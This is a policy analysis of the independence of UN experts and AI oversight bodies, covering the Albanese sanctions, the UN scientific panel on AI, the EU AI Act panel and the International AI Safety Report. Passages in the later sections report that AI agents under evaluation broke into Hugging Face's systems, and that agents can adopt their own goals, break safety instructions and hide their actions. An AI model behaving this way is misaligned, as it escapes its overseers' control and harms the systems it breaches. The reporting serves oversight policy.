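The next case tested whether the protection covered private lawsuits. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 he told a magazine that businesses appeared to have influenced Malaysian courts. Companies and lawyers filed four defamation suits seeking a total of $112 million. The UN Secretary-General determined that Cumaraswamy had spoken in an official capacity, but the Malaysian government did not pass this finding on to the courts, which let the first suit go ahead.

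In an advisory opinion in April 1999, the International Court of Justice held that Cumaraswamy was immune from legal process for the interview and that Malaysia should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding. National courts must give such a finding great weight and can set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. They must also decide on immunity at the start, since an expert who wins after years of litigation has already suffered much of the harm. The International Court added that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay the costs.

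These opinions protect experts from their own governments and from lawsuits. Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, faced a different problem when a foreign government imposed financial sanctions on her without taking her to court.

The United States sanctioned Albanese in July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused her of "biased and malicious activities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overrides US sanctions on UN official for backing Israel war crime* (2026). The legal ground was that she had directly engaged with the International Criminal Court (ICC), according to Global Sanctions' *US Court grants temporary injunction blocking US ICC sanctions on Francesca Albanese* (2026). She had recommended that the court prosecute Israeli and American nationals. Albanese says the sanctions are part of a wider US strategy to weaken international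 accountability, Arab News' *Federal judge blocks US sanctions against UN expert on Palestinian territories* (2026) reports.

The US sanctions left Francesca Albanese without a bank account, barred from the United States and cut off from major American universities, according to The Online Citizen's *US judge blocks Trump sanctions on UN Palestine expert Francesca Albanese* (2026). The executive order behind them also threatened fines and up to 20 years in prison for people who shared evidence with the ICC or Albanese, according to Akram-Boshar's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (2026). A monitor with no power to demand documents depends on people who are willing to send them, so that threat could harm her work more than losing a bank account.

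Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that the sanctions "need to be reversed", according to GCHRAGD's *Oral Update by High Commissioner Volker Turk* (2025). But the UN declined to authorise legal action on her behalf, possibly because it was reluctant to let a national court rule on a UN expert's status. Her husband and her daughter, a US citizen, sued instead.

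The courts have since gone back and forth:

- On 13 May 2026 Judge Richard Leon suspended the sanctions. Leon found that they rested solely on her encouraging the ICC to act, and that they probably violated her right to free speech, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks sanctions against UN expert on Palestine* (2026).
- On 15 June an appeals court let the government enforce them again while its appeal continued. Ben-David (2026), in *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions*, notes that the court did not decide whether they were lawful. The government had argued that Leon was interfering with the president's control of foreign policy.
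- On 23 November another judge, Jesse Furman, ruled in a separate case that the government may not punish Americans for sharing information with the ICC or with Albanese. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, according to Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*.

Furman's ruling removes much of the threat to Albanese's American sources, but it is not a decision on the sanctions against her. The protection she and her sources have won so far comes from the US Constitution, not from her status as a UN expert. An expert sanctioned by a country without independent courts could not count on the same protection.

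The convention on UN privileges gives experts immunity from "legal process" for what they say and write on a mission. A government can argue that freezing an expert's assets is not legal process. The UN can reply that the convention also entitles experts to whatever protection they need to work independently, and that they cannot work that way for long without access to a bank. The UN's argument is better, because otherwise a state could do by decree what it may not allow through a lawsuit under the Cumaraswamy opinion. A UN body could ask the International Court of Justice to settle the question, as the Economic and Social Council did in the Mazilu and Cumaraswamy cases.

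### When is pressure legitimate?

Governments can reasonably object that someone has to hold the experts to account. Nobody elects a special rapporteur, and a government can't appeal against a report that gets the facts wrong. Immunity also prevents people from suing an expert who has defamed them. The International Court of Justice warned in its 1999 opinion that UN agents must take care not to exceed their functions.

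European states as well as the United States have criticized Albanese. Ben-David reports that in March 2026 Britain joined France and Germany in expressing concern about her conduct and called for an investigation into a series of her comments. In one, made at a meeting in Doha, she referred to a "common enemy of humanity" when speaking about Israel, according to the same article.

Her case therefore helps distinguish accountability from retaliation. An investigation would examine what she said, hear her side and compare her conduct with rules set beforehand. Sanctions let one of the governments she had criticised act as accuser and judge, and they also punished her family. Even someone who thinks her comments were indefensible should prefer an investigation, because other governments can copy the sanctions and use them against experts whose work they dislike.

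Renewal votes are also easier to defend than the other methods. A regular review forces states to consider whether a body has finished its work or done it badly. Some of the members who pressed for changes to the Sudan panel's dates also supported its work. When Russia ended the North Korea panel, it had to vote in public and give reasons that other governments could judge. States do not have to explain late payments or unanswered letters, so these are the hardest to justify as accountability.

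States can use codes of conduct to restrain experts without ending their mandates. The Human Rights Council adopted one for its special procedures in 2007. The code requires experts to let governments respond to allegations, to consider their replies and to show restraint in public. In 2008 the experts set up a procedure for governments and others to complain to the Coordination Committee, a small group of fellow experts. An expert who persistently breaches the code can be denied a second term.

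The procedure protects experts from governments, but colleagues may be reluctant to criticise each other, and they have few penalties to choose from between giving advice and ending a career. A government that loses a complaint can say that the experts protected one of their own. It would be safer to let a few outside judges establish the facts in serious cases, as at the World Bank's Inspection Panel. The judges could also publish their findings and recommend a correction or a warning. Governments would still have to accept that a report can be harsh and unwelcome without breaking the rules.

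### Protections that have held

A permanent mandate has been the strongest protection. The treaty committees have lost sessions, but no state can end one with a veto. Albanese's mandate is similarly secure. The UN created it in 1993 to last until the Israeli occupation ends, so it needs no renewal vote, unlike the Eritrea mandate, which the Council votes on every year. But states that believe the mandate is biased have no regular opportunity to change it, and some may turn to cruder methods instead.

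Assessed budgets, which all members must pay into, have worked less well. They stop a government from funding only the monitors it likes, but they offer no protection when large contributors do not pay. In ISHR's *At a crossroads*, civil society groups also criticise the UN's formula for calculating the committees' resources, which is based on past work. They want a fixed calendar of reviews, so that the budget can be based on planned work. In December 2024 the General Assembly did not endorse the committee chairs' proposal for an eight-year calendar, according to a United Nations meeting record. A calendar would cost states money and stop them from postponing a review by sending a report late.

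Permanent staff can keep an investigation going when members change or money runs short. The UN's country investigations mostly employ people on temporary contracts, and they suffer a serious loss of knowledge as those people leave, according to ISHR's record. The sanctions Ombudsperson has had to work on a consultant's contract and with borrowed staff. Such arrangements save states money and let them close an office quickly, but they also give investigators who may be out of work in three months good reason to look for other jobs.

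Immunity costs governments little money but limits what their courts can do. People whom an expert has wronged should still have a remedy, and the convention already requires the UN to provide ways of settling such disputes. The convention also allows the Secretary-General to waive immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. Experts facing sanctions also need practical help, such as a bank willing to hold their money and payment of their legal fees by the UN.

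## How is the UN's scientific panel on AI designed, and how independent is it?

Governments cannot change what the UN AI Panel publishes, so its 40 experts have more control over their text than the scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments must approve line by line. The AI panel is weaker in other respects. It has no founding rule for handling members' conflicts of interest, depends on donors and borrowed UN staff, and cannot demand evidence from AI companies. Since taking office in February 2026, its members have published a preliminary report and a brief on a single incident.

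### What the founding resolution provides

The UN General Assembly established the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution carries out a promise governments made in the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel.

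| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | 40 people, serving in their personal capacity for three years |
| Selection | The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Limits on membership | At most two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees |
| Interests | Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so |
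| Work | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on existing research, plus briefs if the panel wants them |
| Contact with governments | Up to two discussions a year with the Assembly, and a presentation at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Excluded subject | Military AI |
| Money and staff | UN support "within existing resources", plus voluntary donations, which must be public |
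| Future | The Assembly may decide on the panel's continuation at its eighty-second session |

Because its report must be "non-prescriptive", the panel can tell governments how often a product's safeguards fail, but it cannot recommend banning the product. This makes the evidence harder to dismiss as campaigning but also easier to ignore, since no government has to reply to the report.

The exclusion of military AI is hard to apply. An AI agent that can find security holes in a company's network might also find them in an army's, but the panel is allowed to assess only the civilian side. Citizen Portal, a news site, reports from a UN press briefing that Secretary-General António Guterres named weaponisation as a major concern. He reportedly wanted the panel to clarify which technologies exist and how people use them, but the resolution does not let it do this for military systems.

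### What the resolution leaves out

The resolution lacks many of the rules that other monitoring bodies rely on. It neither allows nor forbids a second term, so members who want one cannot know whose approval they will need. It does not stagger the terms. It also has no procedure for removing a member who stops working or hides a payment, so there is no penalty for breaking the duty to disclose.

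The lack of a recusal rule matters more than it might on a purely academic panel, because one member works for Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. In September 2026, the panel published a brief about an incident at OpenAI. The resolution required this member to disclose the job, but it does not specify whether someone in that position should help write such a brief, or who should decide.

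The resolution also gives the panel no right to information from companies and no rules of procedure. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, contrasts the panel with the scientific panels on climate and biodiversity, where a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to work out the rules and then administer them.

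The panel writes its own rules, which keeps it out of governments' control but also lets members decide how strictly to police one another. When the Assembly appointed them, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Five months later, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) found that neither the preliminary report nor the documents on the panel's organisation explained how the panel secures its independence.

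### How the drafts changed

Some of these gaps were not in the original plan. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, issued a first version, the zero draft, on 19 March 2025 and four revisions by 17 July, according to the timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the zero draft proposed a panel with two tiers. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to run the panel's work, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to it. Members of both could serve two three-year terms. The first Expert Committee would serve only two years, so the two committees' terms would never end together.

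Business groups commented on the draft resolution paragraph by paragraph. The International Chamber of Commerce (2025) welcomed the small Expert Committee and asked for the text to make clear that the panel would do no new research and that company scientists count as experts. The final resolution confines the panel to existing research and lets company employees serve, though the chamber's comments may not have caused either provision.

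The first revision, dated 15 May, gave governments a much larger role. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. A 20-member committee would choose the panel's 40 members. The Plenary would elect half of the committee from states' nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.

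CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that, less than three weeks later, the new text replaced both bodies with an open call and a list from the Secretary-General. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a bigger say in nominations and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final design is much closer to what the richer countries wanted.

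The rule on disclosing conflicts of interest changed between drafts of the resolution. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests. The second revision only "encourages" them to do so, although it covers "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The third revision, 20 days later, requires disclosure but drops those three adjectives. The final resolution keeps this version, so a member might argue that it doesn't cover a merely perceived conflict.

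Negotiators also disagreed over the limits on membership. The third revision allowed at most two members of the same nationality. The fourth revision replaced this with a limit of two members with the same affiliation and dropped an instruction to consider governments' nominations. The final text includes both limits and the instruction.

### The alternative of a council of states

In April 2025, while the zero draft was under discussion, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a different balance in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They wanted governments to have a formal say over the annual report and companies to have a smaller role in writing it.

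Their plan had three layers:

- **A council of 40 states**, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. It would approve the experts and the final report, and advise on the budget.
- **A committee of 15–20 experts** with renewable two-year terms, who would draft the annual report. People with jobs in government or industry could not join, nor could consultants who earned significant sums from either. Former employees could.
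- **Four working groups of 15–20 specialists each**, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each could include up to three people with ties to industry.

Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote to the report, but changing the experts' words would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states. Fourteen states could therefore protect a passage by refusing to amend it, which makes this a much better rule than the climate panel's requirement of consensus.

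But the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the whole report, so 14 states could block approval. The working groups' reports would limit the harm, as the climate panel's full reports do, because each group would publish its own drafts without needing the council's approval.

Morse and colleagues argue that governments publicise and use a report more if they have supported it. That is plausible, but an annual council vote would also give governments a regular chance to bargain over awkward findings. The handful of countries that build the most advanced AI systems would have strong reasons to do so.

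The panel that governments created is more independent of states than this proposal, because its reports need no vote. But it has closer ties to companies. The proposal's ban on people with jobs in industry would have kept at least seven of the panel's 40 members off the proposed main expert committee, judging by the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*.

### Choosing the 40

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each seat. According to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Guterres then sent the Assembly 40 names for 40 seats, so delegates could accept or refuse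 the list but could not choose between candidates.

The United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

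The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The delegate also objected to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

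The resolution limits the panel to describing evidence, so it does not support the fear of regulation. The complaint about transparency in choosing members is stronger, because three UN offices cut 2,600 applications to 40 and the resolution does not require a ranking like the one that constrains the choice of special rapporteurs.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his close links with Russian institutions and what its delegate described as a role managing a leading state-owned bank. The UN's list identifies him more precisely as managing director of "human-centric AI" at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine's concern about a conflict of interest was reasonable, but the Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39 candidates.

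The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. At least eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, although the UN lists only two under that country. Two members, a Senegalese and a Latvian, are at Princeton, the most allowed from any one institution. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may be safer from pressure by Senegal's government than one who works in Senegal, but may also know less about how people there use AI.

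### The first report and the Global Dialogue

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Ressa is a Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs had about four months before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created.

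Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy at the Dialogue, which cannot regulate anything. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Governments lowered their ambitions for the Dialogue over successive drafts. The third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the fourth provided for a negotiated declaration. The final text calls only for the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations and agree on "common understandings".

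The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The report covers seven areas, from the state of AI science to jobs, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

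In its FAQ, the UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July. The panel lowered expectations by calling that report preliminary, and the UN (2026) now promises the first comprehensive report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The label was sensible, because the panel's 40 members had only four months, meet mostly online and had to invent their procedures as they went.

Tucker and colleagues object that the report presents a consensus, although the panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree. The report notes that "no member endorses every point", but readers cannot tell which points divided the members, or whether two members objected or 19. Tucker and colleagues also ask why catastrophic risk and the most advanced models get much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, and observe that this emphasis matches the research interests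 of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the definition of AI in the panel's report because it leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this definition will overlook those people's responsibility. But the report also attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, so the problem is more inconsistency than omission.

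At least one passage comes close to the limits of the panel's mandate. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, the panel responds to the concentration of AI in a few countries by proposing a Global AI Fund that the UN would help run. This looks like a policy recommendation that would give the UN a larger role.

### What evidence can the panel reach?

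The panel relies on what others have published or choose to share. It may consult outside experts informally, and Citizen Portal reports that a UN official told reporters the panel would exchange information with private laboratories. But the panel cannot check whether companies have left anything out.

Tucker and colleagues note that the panel's preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Examples include benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. The criticism is fair, though the panel may have had few alternatives if nobody outside the companies had measured the same thing. The panel could at least mark which figures came from a company with a stake in the result, and state how much less confidence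 it places in them.

The panel's first brief tested these limits. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its assessment of the incident on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. A body that needed governments to approve every line could not have responded so fast. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke pointed out in June.

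The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio identified three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that the system's makers did not intend, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system, not a laboratory.

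The panel drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will remain controllable.

Outsiders can check the conclusion about security more easily than the one about the agent's goal. A reasonably complete account of the break-in would show whether basic security was missing. To judge whether an agent had adopted its own goal, outsiders would want to know how OpenAI had trained it, what instructions it had received and what it did at each step. OpenAI presumably has the fullest record of this, but the resolution did not oblige it to give the panel any of it. The panel partly made up for this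 by comparing the incident with wider research on AI agents, which makes the general concern more credible but cannot show what happened in this case.

### Companies and donors

Oweke reports that governments widely agreed the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. The UN lists Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. None of them is listed as American, and each company has only one member on the panel, so the limits on members per nationality and per employer don't affect them. The limit of two members per employer would in principle allow 20 companies to fill all 40 seats.

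There are good reasons to include some of these people, since much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside companies and four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest. But a member who knows how an employer tests its models may be unable to share that knowledge, and colleagues who lack it may find it hard to challenge the member's account. Morse and colleagues dealt with this better by letting industry specialists join working groups but not the committee that writes the annual report.

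The panel's dependence on donors is less visible. The resolution provides UN support only within existing resources, and the UN has been cancelling meetings for lack of cash, which leaves donors to pay for much of what the panel needs beyond borrowed staff. The members are also unpaid. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warned that this would make it harder for experts from poorer countries to take part, because their employers may be short of resources.

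The preliminary report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, no conditions and no distinction between cash and in-kind support. The resolution requires contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that standard, because it doesn't show whether a donor gave $10,000 for plane tickets or pays most of the staff. Tucker and colleagues also found no declarations of individual members' interests.

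These critics disclosed connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The critics want the panel to disclose such connections too, so that readers can take them into account.

In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology the panel assesses. In response, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Its FAQ presents disclosure as the way to keep the panel impartial, but someone still has to decide what to do about an acknowledged conflict, and the resolution doesn't assign anyone to do so.

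Such ties do not prove that the panel treated anyone leniently. Its brief on OpenAI's agents, published four days before the article, was hardly favourable to the company. A donor's influence would more likely affect which subjects the panel chooses, because experts and donors who share an outlook may consider the same questions important without anyone applying pressure. This would be very difficult to detect unless the panel explained how it chooses its topics.

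Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal, full public declarations from every member, and a common fund so that no government's money pays for a particular report. The common fund would be the most useful measure against donor influence, because it would keep gifts from being tied to particular results. Making members' declarations public would be a small step, since the UN already collects the information and some other scientific bodies publish theirs.

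### Governments and the UN's own offices

The resolution gives governments no power to filter the panel's findings, though Tucker and colleagues thought this was unclear. Governments may question the co-chairs up to twice a year and hear the report at the Dialogue, but they do not vote on it. The UN's FAQ states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

Governments have kept some indirect influence. They set the dates of the Dialogue, and so the panel's deadlines. They could put forward candidates, whom the Secretary-General had to consider, and the resolution does not exclude people with government roles. Besides Neznamov, the members include Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Matsuo is also a professor at the University of Tokyo, and chairing an advisory committee does not mean taking orders from the government.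 But if the panel assesses Japan's AI strategy, readers will want to know whether he took part.

Accounts differ on who runs the secretariat. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to ODET and wanted to draw on a working group of many UN agencies instead. Tucker and colleagues write that the secretariat sits within ODET, which has its own policy agenda. The UN's documents are consistent with both accounts. The zero draft named ODET, ITU and UNESCO, the second revision deleted all three, and the final resolution refers to the working group. But according to the FAQ and the September press release, ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from ITU and UNESCO.

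The three bodies that governments had removed from the text therefore ended up supporting the panel, after also reviewing its candidates. Oweke describes UN agencies as rivals for donors' money and for mandates on AI, so it matters which of them supports the panel. The UN calls the secretariat's role "enabling" and says that it does not direct the science. But the role includes "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, whereas Oweke says governments intended only administrative and logistical help. The experts are unpaid and have full-time jobs, so they will be tempted to ask often, and any staff who write first drafts will have some influence over the final text.

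The panel could reduce this risk by choosing its own small drafting team that answers only to the co-chairs. For now, the money for that team would have to come from the UN offices or donors that the panel is trying to stay independent of.

### What happens in 2027 and 2029?

All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. Unless the Assembly reappoints some of them, nobody on the next panel will have written one of its reports. The Assembly could prevent all the terms from ending together again by drawing lots in 2029 to give half the new members a shorter first term, as the Human Rights Committee did.

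The General Assembly may decide on the panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Early drafts said that governments "shall" review the panel, but the final text says only that its continuation "may be considered and decided upon". The panel has no expiry date, so it will continue if the Assembly makes no decision, but it will run out of members in 2029 unless the Secretary-General proposes a new list of candidates and the Assembly appoints them.

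No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not end the panel alone, as Russia ended the panel on North Korea. The 117 votes for the panel also suggest it would survive a vote today. The review is therefore a good opportunity to add rules on renewal, recusal and removal. But the review would also let governments bring back the Plenary they dropped in 2025, and some may ask for that in return for better rules.

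## What would a body need in order to monitor advanced AI?

The UN AI Panel summarises other people's published research, whereas a monitor would have to find out whether a particular company had followed a particular rule. A government can learn from a research summary that AI agents sometimes break out of test environments, but not whether one company has switched off the logs on the agents it is testing this week. To find that out, a monitor would need a rule to check against and access to the company's models and records. It would also have to keep secrets and report while the model is still in use.

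Nuclear inspectors have an unusually clear unit of measurement, and AI has no equivalent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts a state's nuclear material and compares the result with the state's own accounts. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, which is eight kilograms for plutonium. The EU's AI Act instead uses the amount of computing that went into training a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). But this threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount of computing.

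Checking what companies do would be easier than judging how dangerous their models are. For example, a monitoring body could check whether a developer ran the safety tests it had promised before it connected a model to the internet, and whether it reported a break-in on time. Scientists who disagree about how dangerous the model is can still agree on these facts, as long as they can see the records.

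Regulators currently have to rely mostly on what AI companies tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

A monitor with that kind of access would hold dangerous information. Anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model. A test report that shows how someone got a model to help design a pathogen could do nearly as much harm. Publishing almost everything, which is a good rule for a prison inspector, would therefore be a bad rule for this monitor.

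Speed has been a problem too. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The UN AI Panel published its brief on 21 September, and the EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October. Two months is fast for a scientific assessment but slow for deciding whether a model should keep running.

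### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel comes closest to being an independent monitor of advanced AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The experts can also send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model.

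*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the terms of membership. Experts apply through an open call, and the European Commission chooses among them. If enough qualified people apply, it must take between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Up to a fifth of the members may come from elsewhere.

The rules on industry ties are much stricter than the UN's. During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare interests that others might reasonably see as a conflict, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Former employees of AI companies can still join, which seems sensible because so many people with practical experience in the field gained it at a company.

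The experts are less independent of the Commission. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew without limit. It appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and picks the members for each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre supply the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to its rules of procedure. An expert who thinks that the AI Office is ignoring a danger therefore has to complain to the institution that decides whether to renew their term.

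An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". They can start work on an alert at any time, without a request from the Commission.
2. A majority of the panel votes for the alert, which takes 31 votes if all 60 seats are occupied.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do.
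4. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes. The Commission can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.
5. If the office decides to do none of this, it closes the alert.

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information, but not when it closes an alert. A rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, can request information with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

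If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read them, for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but if the case for an alert depends on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 people who vote for it will have to trust colleagues' descriptions of evidence they cannot see. Under the regulation, experts are also paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid.

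After the special meeting in October, the panel's members helped the AI Office by contributing questions to its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That news item, from late November, mentions no qualified alert. This is weak evidence that the alert procedure is too hard to use, because the panel had existed for less than six months and had only just met in person for the first time. The panel may also achieve more by helping an office that can compel answers than by issuing a formal warning.

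The law behind the panel is the larger weakness. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the Hugging Face break-in fell into what Uuk's summary calls "a murky area for enforcement". The AI Office's safety unit also has only about 40 people, so although an alert can reach them in seconds, they may not have anyone free to investigate it.

### The International AI Safety Report

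The International AI Safety Report has a different strength in that one person has the final word on its content. The UK government commissioned the report after the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio as its chair.

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chooses the writers and decides the report's scope and wording. An advisory panel nominated by states comments on drafts and must meet at least twice. The chair tries to reach consensus with the panel but decides if they can't agree. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later one. The panel has nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the EU, the UN and the OECD, according to the UK government's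 *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

Governments have deleted charts from climate summaries, but they cannot do so with this report. It also shows readers what the dissenters objected to, which is a better way to record disagreement than the UN AI Panel's general disclaimer that no member endorses every point. But the report depends heavily on its chair, whom a single government chose. It makes no policy recommendations, and it summarises research, so the chair's authority over the text does not include access to a company's unpublished records.

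### Why advisers and inspectors have different jobs

In past efforts to control dangerous technologies, states usually separated the people who advise from the people who check compliance. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts advises on how new science affects the ban on chemical weapons. The experts serve in their personal capacity. States nominate them, and the Director-General appoints them for three-year terms, renewable once. Separate full-time staff inspect chemical plants and collect samples.

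Both groups responded to the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. A staff team travelled there and established what had happened by taking samples, which designated laboratories analysed. The Director-General separately asked the advisory board about new types of nerve agent, and the board considered what states should watch for everywhere. In 2019 the convention's members added agents of the kind used in the attack to their list of controlled chemicals.

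The IAEA's inspectors are agency staff who install seals and cameras and take samples, but they do not decide whether a state has broken its obligations. The Director General reports their findings to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council.

One practical reason for keeping the jobs apart is that inspection is repetitive, full-time work, which a professor who gives the organisation a few weeks a year cannot do properly. Inspectors must keep a record of who handled each sample, because a finding cannot be trusted without one. They also see the secrets of competing companies and hostile governments, so they need staff rules that forbid them to take those secrets to another employer.

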